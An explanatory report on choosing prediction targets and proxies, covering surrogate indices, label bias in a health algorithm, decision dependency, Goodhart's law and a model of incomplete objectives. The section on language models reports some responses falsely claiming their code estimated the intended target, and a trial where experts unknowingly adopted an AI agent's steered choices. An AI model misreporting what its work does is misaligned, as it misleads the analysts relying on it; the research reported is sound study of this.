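The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so assuming the early effect would last gave an estimate that was much too high. With six quarters of data, the index came close to the nine-year result, and its standard error was at least a third smaller than the original trial's. However, the researchers knew six quarters were enough only because they already had the nine-year result. With three quarters, the index gave an estimate of 4.2 points, which was well below the measured effect but would have looked precise because its standard error was only 0.4. Athey and colleagues hope researchers will build a library showing which early outcomes have worked for which kinds of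 programme.

They also show how far off the index can be when Prentice's condition is the only one that fails. If the action changes the final outcome by at most c among people with the same early outcomes and features, the index is off by at most c. The analyst has to judge from experience how large c might be, because no one can learn it from the experiment until the final outcomes arrive.

### The surrogate paradox

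An action can improve a surrogate that is positively linked to the goal and still make the goal worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Suppose a subscription service emails a random half of its 2,000 new customers, urging them to use the product. It then counts how many customers are active in the first month and how many renew after a year.

| | No emails | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Active customers | 400 | 600 |
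| Renewal rate among active customers | 60% | 45% |
| Inactive customers | 600 | 400 |
| Renewal rate among inactive customers | 20% | 10% |
| Total renewals | 240 + 120 = 360 | 270 + 40 = 310 |

The emails raise the share of active customers from 40% to 60%, and active customers renew more often than inactive ones in both groups. Yet the renewal rate falls from 36% to 31%. A surrogate index based on the customers without emails would predict a rise to 44%, because it would apply that group's renewal rates, 60% for active customers and 20% for inactive ones, to the customers who get emails.

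In medicine, relying on an intermediate outcome has led to the approval of a harmful drug. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that was approved because it reduced ventricular arrhythmias, irregular heartbeats associated with cardiac death. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

Even showing that the surrogate causes the goal to improve doesn't rule out the paradox. The definition in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) covers cases where an action raises the surrogate on average, the surrogate raises the goal on average, and the action still lowers the goal. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who analysed the paradox in 2013, proposed three questions for judging the danger, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarises:

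- Could the action harm the goal directly, without going through the surrogate? Emails might annoy people.
- Could the link between the surrogate and the goal be due to something else? Keen customers might both use the product and renew.
- Could the action change the surrogate for different people from those whose outcome depends on it? Emails might make casual customers more active, which has no effect on whether they renew, while leading keen customers to mute the app and lose interest.

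*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. People with higher surrogate values must have better final outcomes, both with the action and without it. The action must not lower any part of the surrogate's distribution. At every level of the surrogate, people who get the action must have final outcomes at least as good as those of people who don't.

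The emails fail the last condition because 45% of active customers who get them renew, compared with 60% of active customers who don't. A firm can check within weeks whether the surrogate has risen, but checking the last condition requires final outcomes from both groups. Until those are available, the best evidence is an earlier experiment with a similar action.

### Clicks, site visits and purchases

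Advertisers have long used clicks as a proxy for purchases. To test this proxy, Dalessandro and colleagues showed ads to randomly chosen web users in each of 58 campaigns. They recorded who clicked, who visited the brand's website and who bought something, usually within a week. For each campaign, they trained one model on each outcome and tested how well all three predicted purchases.

Models trained on clicks had, on average, a 0.49 chance of ranking a random buyer above a random non-buyer, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A second measure divided the number of buyers in the top-ranked fifth of users by the number in a random fifth. With the full set of features, this ratio was 0.91 for models trained on clicks, 1.21 for those trained on purchases and 1.61 for those trained on site visits.

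Site visits were a better training target than purchases, even for predicting purchases. Dalessandro and colleagues explain that training on visits adds bias, because not all visitors buy, but reduces variance, because there are many more visitors than buyers. The advantage appeared mainly in campaigns with few purchases, and neither target was clearly better in campaigns with many.

Clicks were also common, but they came from the wrong people. The researchers suspect that years of judging advertisements by clicks had encouraged flashy designs that attract clicks but convey little about the brand.

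This study is good evidence about who will buy after seeing an advertisement, but weaker evidence about whom the advertisement persuades. Dalessandro and colleagues argue that site visits should also help identify the people it persuades, because visits can help predict who will buy without seeing it. But comparing the two predictions has the same weakness as subtracting one churn model's predictions from another's.

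### Discounts and long-term revenue

Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, used a surrogate index to decide which digital subscribers of *The Boston Globe* should get a discount. In August 2018 the newspaper cut the price for 806 subscribers from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. It chose them at random from about 45,000, with a higher chance of selection for those predicted to be more likely to cancel.

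The newspaper cared about revenue over three years. The researchers predicted it from each subscriber's payments in the first six months and the number of articles the subscriber read in each of 20 sections of the website. They then trained a targeting policy on the predictions. After 18 months, they compared policies trained on different targets by the revenue subscribers had actually generated.

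| Target used to train the policy | Result over 18 months |
|---|---|
| Revenue in the first one to six months | No detectable gain over giving no discounts |
| Surrogate index from the first month | No detectable gain |
| Surrogate index from the first two to six months | Significant gain |
| Actual 18-month revenue | About $8 more per subscriber than the six-month index, within the range of chance |

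Early revenue is a poor target for discounts because a discount lowers revenue before any benefit from keeping subscribers longer appears. A subscriber who stayed for the eight weeks paid about $15.50 less. One month was too short even for the index, because the price hadn't yet gone back up.

Yang and colleagues prove that the index leads to the best policy as long as it gets the sign of every comparison between actions right for each type of subscriber, even if it doesn't predict revenue exactly. Fernández-Loría and Provost apply the same reasoning to biased estimates of effects.

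In a second experiment, with about 95,000 subscribers, the newspaper tried a thank-you email, a gift card and four discounts. Yang and colleagues estimate that their policies from the two experiments were worth $4 million to $5 million over three years. This estimate relies on the index's predictions of three-year revenue, so it is weaker evidence than the 18-month comparison. That comparison is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of $24 per subscriber to a gain of $5, relative to the policy trained on actual revenue.

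Even a firm that can wait for the final outcome may do better with an earlier one. Huang and Ascarza (2024), in *Doing More with Less*, show that targeting based on long-term outcomes can fail when the outcome is the sum of repeated actions, such as purchases, because noise accumulates over time. They recommend using short-term signals instead.

A firm needs some idea of how quickly an effect fades before it can choose how long to measure it. Suppose an offer raises a customer's spending by $1 in the first month and has no effect afterwards, while each month's spending varies independently with a standard deviation of $20. Over a year, the effect on total spending is still $1, but the standard deviation grows to about $69. The firm would need twelve times as many customers to detect the effect in the yearly total as in the first month. If the offer instead raised spending by $1 every month,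 the yearly effect would be $12, and it would be easier to detect in the total than in a single month.

### How often early and final results disagree

Online platforms run thousands of experiments a year, most of them too short to measure the outcomes they care about. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that early and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they couldn't find any experiment where a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

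These figures are reassuring about measuring the same thing for less time, but they are weaker evidence for replacing one measure with another, such as retention with clicks. Two months is also a short time for a subscription business. And if many tests show no clear effect at either date, the early and later decisions will often match because both are to do nothing.

An effect can grow or shrink a lot over time without changing sign. When Pinterest tested notification badges, the increase in daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5%. At the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more ads were sometimes more than twice as large after a year as after two months. In either case, a firm that used the early estimate to weigh benefits against drawbacks could make the wrong decision.

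Early effects sometimes reverse, particularly after changes to prices, aggressive charging in games, or changes to content quality, including when platforms rank content by engagement. When Facebook sent only relevant notifications, people spent less time on the site at first, but more than the control group after a year. Sigerson and colleagues add that there is little published evidence on how effects change over time. Platforms usually end experiments with very large early effects, good or bad, so the ones that run for months aren't typical.

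A platform can use its past experiments to learn how early effects relate to later ones, but simply correlating the two estimated effects across experiments gives a biased answer. Suppose a new feature does nothing, but the group that gets it happens to include more keen users. Both early activity and long-term retention will then look better in that group. Across many such experiments, the two estimated effects will be correlated even though neither is real. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves, then compare the early effect in one half with the long-term effect in the other. Any real effect will be present in both halves, but chance differences between the groups in one half will be unrelated to those in the other.

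Even a relationship that held in past experiments can fail when a team starts designing for the proxy. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, then starts sending notifications every seven days. The notifications raise activity on day 7, but the reason it once predicted later activity no longer applies.

In *When Proxy Metrics Break*, a blog post updated in May 2026, Spotify data scientist Mårten Schultzberg describes real experiments he has seen in which teams raised a proxy by 20% while the long-term metric barely moved. In his example, better recommendations raise the number of likes for songs because people enjoy the music more, which should also make them stay, but a bigger like button raises likes without improving the music. Forecasts of customer value can have the same problem, because a team that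 raises one of the inputs will see the forecast rise too.

Schultzberg gives no details of the experiments, so we can't tell from his account how common the problem is. His account is still compatible with the Netflix result, because extending a test of the same metric is different from designing a feature to raise a proxy. He recommends using several proxies that differ from one another, and asking whether each change should improve the long-term outcome or only the proxy. For major changes, Spotify often keeps 10% of users on the old version for several weeks to compare retention.

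Sometimes a firm can measure the final outcome during the experiment, but the effect is too small to detect reliably. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes combining the two measures:

Blended effect = a × effect on the proxy + (1 − a) × effect on the final metric

The best weights are approximately proportional to

(Σ + (1 + z²) × 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the true effects on the two metrics across experiments, and Γ contains the covariances of those effects with the effect on the final metric. Ω measures how much the metrics vary between individual users, n is the number of users in each group, and z is the threshold for statistical significance. As n grows, the noise term 2Ω/n shrinks and the weight shifts to the final metric.

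In Chou's baseline simulation, the true effects on the proxy and the final metric have a correlation of 0.8. If each effect is measured in units of its typical size, the formula gives the proxy about 99% of the weight with 1,000 users in each group, 56% with 20,000 and 20% with 100,000. Chou concludes that firms with better proxies should run more, smaller experiments. But a firm has to estimate the correlation from past experiments. If those experiments tested better recommendations, the formula would give likes too much weight in a test of a bigger like button.

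## Checking that the recorded label measures what is meant

A firm can choose the right quantity to predict and still train its model on a column that measures something else. Construct validity is the degree to which a recorded variable measures the concept it stands for. Suppose a subscription service measures dissatisfaction by counting complaints to its helpline, and some customers rarely complain because they don't speak the helpline's language well. A model trained on complaints will rate these customers as content even when they are unhappy. Random errors, such as a few mistyped dates, tend to cancel out in a large dataset, but this error is systematic, so more data would make the model's estimates more precise without correcting them.

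In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) write Y* for the concept that decision-makers care about and Y for the label that stands in for it. Any model trained on Y depends on an assumption about how Y relates to Y*, and developers often assume without discussion that the two are equal. Testing on held-out data can't reveal an error in that assumption, because the test compares predictions with Y and nobody has a record of Y*.

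### Predicted cost as a measure of need

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of these algorithms, which is widely used. It uses a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and past costs but not race, to predict what a patient's care will cost the following year. Health systems treat this prediction as a measure of need, which seems reasonable because sicker patients usually cost more.

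The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked family doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers could then compare the scores with both costs and illness.

| | Black patients | White patients |
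|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic illnesses at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. But at the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker, with higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and anaemia, and worse kidney function.

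The explanation is that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Comparing overall averages would have hidden the problem, because Black patients had more illnesses and therefore cost more on average ($8,442 compared with $7,540).

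To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally healthy. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, so a model that had to predict them would probably change the list less.

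### Changing the label

The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label, and tested them on the held-out third of the data. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
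| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients in the group almost doubled between the first label and the last, even though all three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well. A developer who looked only at accuracy could have defended any of these labels.

Doctors made many of the final enrolment decisions but did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with the same scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

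The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients in its own national data. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced future cost as the target with an index that combined health and cost, and kept the rest of the model the same, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It depends partly on diagnoses, and patients who seldom see a doctor receive fewer of them, so the true gap in health may be wider than the measured one. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that ranking patients by need also assumes that the neediest benefit most, and they didn't test which patients the programme helped.

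### Ways to check a label

Obermeyer and others later reported in their *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* that it was "far more common" for an algorithm to have the wrong target than to have the right one and predict it badly for some groups (quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, 2021). This finding is based on the algorithms they happened to work on, so it isn't an estimate for the whole industry.

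Sometimes a better measurement than the recorded label exists. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) compares two labels for diabetes: a diagnosis, which depends on how often someone sees a doctor, and a blood test given to everyone in the study population. But instruments can also be biased. In an example from *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022), pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, missed dangerously low levels about three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. A model trained on those readings to control ventilators could adjust them wrongly or too late.

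The features a model relies on can also reveal that its label measures the wrong thing. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These have little to do with strokes, but they are signs that someone uses a lot of healthcare, so the model may have partly learned to predict who gets diagnosed rather than who has a stroke.

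Another method, which Guerdan and colleagues call outcome cross-validation, is to train a model on one proxy and test it on others that experts also consider relevant. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) did this with data released by Obermeyer's team, checking how well two models predicted whether a patient would have at least three chronic diseases a year later. But costs, hospital visits and diagnoses all depend on access to care, so they can agree with each other and share the same bias. The analyst therefore has to make the comparison separately for each group of people for whom the label might be biased differently.

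*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a tool that compares candidate labels by group in this way. AEquity needed only 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, to identify the least biased of the three labels in the table. A firm could check its complaints data with a similarly small sample, for example by interviewing a few hundred customers, including some who never complain.

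Developers can find some problems without any data. Guerdan and colleagues recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment in which developers imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what could still go wrong. If the model predicted health-care costs perfectly, a very sick patient who can't get to a doctor would still have a low score. Similarly, a model that predicts churn perfectly can still direct every offer to customers whom the offer drives away.

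### When earlier decisions change the outcome

An accurate label can still mislead, because earlier decisions about the same people may have changed the outcome it records. This distortion is called decision dependency. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) argues that decision-makers need to predict what would happen in a counterfactual scenario, such as one without treatment, while the model learns from what happened under whatever treatment people received.

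Take a segment of 1,000 similar customers, most of whom received a retention call.

| | Customers | Left | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Not called | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Whole segment | 1,000 | 160 | 16% |

A model trained on all 1,000 customers will estimate the segment's churn risk at 16%. If nobody called the customers in another segment and 20% of them left, the model will rank that segment as riskier. The firm may then decide that the first segment is safe to ignore. If it stops calling them, about 400 customers will leave next time instead of 160, assuming the called and uncalled customers were otherwise comparable.

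Let q(x) be the share of customers with features x who received a call. The average recorded outcome is then

E[Y | X = x] = q(x)S1(x) + (1 − q(x))S0(x) = S0(x) − q(x)U(x)

whereas the firm needs the baseline risk:

E[Y(0) | X = x] = S0(x)

In the example, 16% = 40% − 0.8 × 30 percentage points. The records understate baseline risk most where the team called many customers and the calls worked well, so the firm may stop calling the very people it was keeping. Where calls drive customers away, the records overstate the risk instead. Testing the model on held-back customers won't reveal either error, because the team called most of those customers too. (A launched model can also alter its own future labels, by changing who gets called.)

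The same problem arises in child welfare. Hotline workers need to know how likely a child is to come to harm if nobody investigates, but many children in the records were investigated and received services. Zhang and Coston (2026) write in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* that models that don't account for this can wrongly classify children who responded well to help as low-risk. Obermeyer's team had to rule out a similar effect, since a programme that greatly improved patients' health would have made the highest-scoring patients look healthier than they would have been without it.

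### Two corrections and their assumptions

Let T equal 1 for customers who received a call and 0 for the rest. The simplest correction is to train only on the customers who weren't called:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

For the segment above, this gives 40%. The other correction, inverse propensity weighting, keeps the same uncalled customers but gives each a weight of

w = 1 / P(T = 0 | X)

and gives called customers a weight of zero. The average of wY then equals E[Y(0) | X]. One customer in five went uncalled, so each uncalled customer counts as five, and the 80 who left count as 400 out of 1,000, which is again 40%.

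The corrections can give different results when a model is too simple to tell segments apart. Suppose the firm has a second segment of 1,000 customers, 900 of whom received no call, and 10% of those 900 left. The baseline risk across both segments is 25%. But only 170 of the 1,100 uncalled customers left, or about 15%, because most of them come from the safer segment. Weighting recovers the correct figure: 80 × 5 + 90 ÷ 0.9 = 500 out of 2,000, or 25%. Weighting also adds noise, because a few customers can count for many. If the team had left only 1% of a segment uncalled, each of those customers would count as 100.

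An analyst can also train one model on everyone, with T as a feature, and set T to 0 when making predictions. The single-model method for estimating uplift also makes these predictions, then subtracts them from the predictions with T set to 1.

These corrections all need two assumptions about how the team chose whom to call:

- **Conditional ignorability.** Among customers with the same recorded features, those who were called would have been just as likely to leave without a call as those who weren't.
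- **Overlap.** Some customers with each combination of features went uncalled.

They also require that one customer's call doesn't affect another customer's decision, which may not hold among friends.

Ignorability is the hardest assumption to defend. The team may have skipped the 200 customers because they had already said they were moving abroad. The other 800 might then have had a baseline risk of only 15%, which would make the segment's baseline risk 20% and the benefit of a call 5 points instead of 30. From the records alone, the segment's baseline risk could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the 800 would have left without a call, to 88%, if all of them would have. If the firm leaves a random share of every segment uncalled, both assumptions hold by design. Its estimates will still be noisier than the raw records suggest, because with 200 uncalled customers the 40% has a standard error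 of about 3.5 points.

Which records to use depends on the decision. A bank deciding whether to lend needs to estimate the risk of default if it makes the loan, so it should train on loans it approved. But the applicants it turned down have no repayment records, a problem Guerdan and colleagues call selective labels. A phone company, by contrast, can see whether a customer it didn't call left.

Correcting a label for the effects of past decisions doesn't improve its construct validity. Even if a health system could estimate perfectly what each patient would cost outside the care programme, it would still be using cost as a proxy for need.

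### How data scientists choose targets

Data scientists rarely design their own measurements, because they usually have to work with data collected for another purpose. Passi and Barocas spent eighteen months observing a corporate data science team. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) call their study the most detailed account so far of how a business problem becomes a prediction task. The team repeatedly changed the task as it found out which data it could get and which outcomes it could predict. Passi and Barocas describe the result as a negotiated translation between the organisation's aims and something a model can learn.

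Guerdan and colleagues then interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about past projects and gave each a hypothetical target to construct. The interviewees tried to satisfy five criteria: validity, simplicity, predictability, portability and resource requirements. They worked by "bricolage", making do with the materials at hand. They tried a target, checked it against the criteria and adjusted it. Some combined several outcomes into one target, as Obermeyer's team did with health and cost. Others abandoned a project when nothing available was good enough.

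Another strategy was to swap one target for another, for example because the first was hard to predict. This can be sensible. Advertisers' models did well to learn from site visits instead of purchases, but the researchers knew that only because they had tested every model on purchases. A team that swaps targets and then reports accuracy on the new one will seem to have made progress whether or not it has. A team under pressure to show good accuracy is also likely to drift towards bad targets that are easier to predict, such as medical costs, which are well recorded, or baseline risk, which is easier to estimate than a treatment effect.

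Fifteen interviews in two fields can't show how often this happens, but they suggest that many teams will find it hard to follow the advice to define the concept first and then collect suitable data. A more realistic rule is to write down the original target before replacing it, and to keep a small sample on which the team can still measure the original.

### Whether language models choose the right target

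Analysts increasingly ask large language models to write their prediction code. Zhang and Coston studied whether these models correct for decision dependency. They tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, six in August 2026 and five newer ones in September. Each request described a modelling problem, listed the columns, showed ten example rows and asked for Python code.

In each of three settings, the right target was the outcome without the intervention. In child welfare, it was the risk of another referral within six months if hotline workers didn't investigate. The healthcare example used synthetic records that Obermeyer's team had released, and the target was a patient's cost without the care programme. In employment, the target was a jobseeker's earnings without a training course.

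Seven versions of the prompt gave different amounts of guidance. The first described only the setting and the data. The next three explained in plain language how the decision affects the outcome and how people will use the predictions, with increasing detail about the target. The fifth stated the target in mathematical notation along with the ignorability assumption. The sixth told the model to train on untreated cases, and the seventh combined the fifth and sixth. The researchers sent each prompt 30 times to each model for each dataset and collected 9,240 responses. They counted a response as correct if its code used one of the three methods described above.

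| Guidance in the prompt | Setting | Six earlier models | Five newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Child welfare | 0% | 23% |
| None | Healthcare | 0% | 2% |
| None | Employment | 20% | 78% |
| Plain description of how the decision affects outcomes | All three | 51% to 57% | 99% to 100% |
| Target, assumption and procedure | All three | 99% to 100% | 100% |

The newer models could nearly always write the right analysis when the prompt explained the situation, even if it didn't name the target. Without that explanation, they usually predicted the recorded outcome, except in employment. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, got all 30 employment responses right but only 7 of 30 in child welfare. Zhang and Coston suspect the models did better on employment because the employment data are famous in research on causal inference, so the models may have seen similar analyses in training.

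Many responses mentioned the problem in the explanation but did not address it in the code. With no guidance, this happened in 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses, 40% of their healthcare responses and 14% of their employment responses. The explanation often included an explicit warning that the predictions reflected past decisions, as in 63 of the 86 child-welfare cases. Analysts can ask for a correction if they read such a warning, but will get the wrong target if they just run the code.

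A less common but worse mistake was to claim that the code estimated the right target when it didn't. In one child-welfare response, the code used every recorded case, but the text said the model could rank children by the risk they would face if nobody investigated. Among the earlier models, about 8% of responses to the plain-language prompts contained a misleading claim, compared with two of 1,350 responses from the newer models.

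When the prompt told the newer models to train on untreated cases, all of them wrote code that did so, but only 21% of the responses named any of the assumptions that make this valid.

The zeros in the table are less serious than they look. The instruction in the basic child-welfare prompt was to predict the re-referral column, so a model that did so followed its instructions. In the healthcare data, only about 0.9% of records were for patients in the programme. Even if the programme changed each participant's costs by $10,000, average costs would change by only $90, although the distortion could be much larger among the highest-risk patients. Zhang and Coston also didn't give the task to human analysts, who might well make the same mistake.

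They advise analysts to state the target, the assumptions and the training population in the prompt, and then to check which column the code predicts, which records it uses, how it weights them and how it produces the predictions. They haven't tested whether this advice helps. The study covered only decision dependency, so it doesn't show whether a language model would flag problems with using cost as a measure of need.

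### Analysts who adopt an agent's choice

An analyst could in principle catch a poor choice of target, but *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, suggests that experts often accept what an AI agent proposes. Fifty specialists in causal analysis used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They made four analytical decisions and then recommended whether to expand the programme or end it. Each decision had two defensible options, and without the participants' knowledge, a coin flip determined which one the agent favoured.

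One decision described in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) was whether to measure outcomes by crop yield per hectare or by yield per dollar of operating costs. That choice can reverse a conclusion. If the advice raises a farm's yield by 10% and its costs by 20%, yield per hectare rises by 10% but yield per dollar falls by about 8%.

Participants chose the option the agent favored in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For the outcome measure alone, Zhang and Coston report 92%. The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences on the analytical decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.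 The agent therefore seems to have influenced the conclusion mainly through the analytical decisions.

When participants explained their decisions afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. A manager who asked why they had chosen a particular target would probably have heard a good reason without learning that it came from the agent.

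Both options were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and the trial doesn't show that experts would accept a plainly wrong target. The task was also fictional and took about an hour. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, though an effect this large is unlikely to depend on the late registration.

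*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a smaller study, did look at mistakes. Twenty professionals took the same data-science hiring test with the help of an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Participants chose how much to delegate, so weaker analysts may have relied on the agent more. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, even though they completed less of the test as a result.

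## What optimisation does to a proxy: Goodhart's law and engagement ranking

A label that passes every check before launch can stop tracking the goal once a firm selects for high label values. Optimisation pressure is the strength of that selection. Picking the better of two sales pages applies very little, picking the best of 100 applies more, and training a recommender on billions of clicks applies a great deal. Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

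### Four mechanisms

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of luck. If a firm tests 100 subject lines for an email and picks the one with the most sales, the winner is probably better than average, but it probably also had a lucky test. Let G be the goal and M the proxy, with

M = G + e

where G and the noise e are independent, normally distributed and have the same variance. Measured in standard deviations of the goal, the proxy then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5 on the proxy. Its expected score on the goal is

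E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(e)) = m/2

which comes to about 1.8. The other half of the winning score is noise.

| Number of candidates | Winner's proxy score | Winner's goal score | Goal score if the firm could see the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

As the number of candidates grows, the winner falls further short of its score but also does better on the goal. The firm is therefore still right to test more subject lines and pick the winner, but it would be wrong to budget for a gain of 3.5. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable, because selecting on any inexact measure also selects for its error.

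Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds for ordinary cases fails for extreme ones. An online shop may find that customers who order more bring in more profit, and so give its best service to those with the most orders. The customers at the very top of that list order a coat in five sizes and send them all back. The shop's data were correct for ordinary customers but were a poor guide to the few it chose. The relationship can fail because the analyst fitted too simple a formula, such as a straight line through a curve, or because a different process takes over at the extremes, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speeds it was built for.

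Causal Goodhart occurs only when someone intervenes to change the proxy. Customers who fill in their profile on a subscription service tend to stay because they were already keen, so the firm can use complete profiles to find customers who are likely to stay. But if it fills in everyone's profile automatically, the number of complete profiles rises and churn doesn't change. The bigger like button in Schultzberg's example fails for the same reason.

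Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. If retention staff earn a bonus for every customer they save, they can log routine calls as threats to leave and then claim to have saved those customers. Customers can also learn that threatening to leave gets them a discount. Manheim and Garrabrant call one version the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras.

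Several mechanisms can operate at once. The staff's false reports are adversarial, and if the firm promotes whoever reports the most rescues, it also selects for luck.

### Is churn-risk targeting a Goodhart failure?

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In the example with groups A to D, there was no useful relationship to collapse. Before the firm had called anyone, groups with a higher baseline risk already tended to have slightly less to gain from the offer. The risk scores contained no noise, nobody gamed them, and the firm didn't try to change them.

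The results still depend on how selective the firm is. The table shows what happens if it makes offers in order of risk.

| Number of offers | Groups reached | Customers saved | Saved per 100 offers | Customers saved with the best list of that length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | All | 900 | 2.25 | 900 |
| 30,000 | A, B and D | 900 | 3 | 1,100 |
| 20,000 | A and B | 600 | 3 | 1,100 |
| 10,000 | A | −200 | −2 | 800 |

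A manager who cut the campaign from 40,000 offers to 20,000 would see better results per offer, then a sudden loss at 10,000. Risk is the wrong quantity at any level of selection, and strong selection only makes the error more expensive, although the pattern looks like extremal Goodhart. The risk list is worse than the best list at every length short of the whole customer base, and it puts group A ahead of group B even if the firm has only one offer to make.

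Goodhart's law matters when riskier customers do benefit more on average, so that S0(x) is a reasonable proxy for U(x). The relationship may still fail among the customers with the highest scores, many of whom have already signed with a competitor. It may also fail later, as customers learn to look risky.

The two problems need different remedies. If a firm's risk model predicts the wrong quantity, updating it more often won't help. The firm has to estimate the offer's effect or use an experiment to correct the scores. A sound proxy that fails under heavy optimisation can still work well for most customers, so the firm can keep it and limit the optimisation, for example by leaving out the most extreme scores, discounting the winner's result and continuing to measure the goal.

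### Objectives that leave something out

An objective can also fail because it omits something its owner values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by L attributes, s_1 to s_L. The owner's utility U(s) and a cost function C(s) both rise with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible. Each attribute s_i also has a minimum value, b_i. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of them.

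Their first theorem is that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it, spend the freed resources on a counted attribute and raise the proxy further, so the state wouldn't be final.

They illustrate the model with a content recommender whose owner values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers find revenue and engagement quality easier to measure, so they count only those two. If no attribute can fall below zero, the recommender might go through these stages:

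| Stage | Each counted attribute | Each omitted attribute | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| Best state for the owner | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first because the attributes it measures are scarce, but does harm later because the attributes it omits have become scarce.

The second theorem gives conditions for unlimited harm. Choose any level of utility, however low. Optimising an incomplete proxy will eventually push utility down to that level or below, provided that the minimum of some omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when the set

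{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact for every u. Loosely, compactness means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than u.

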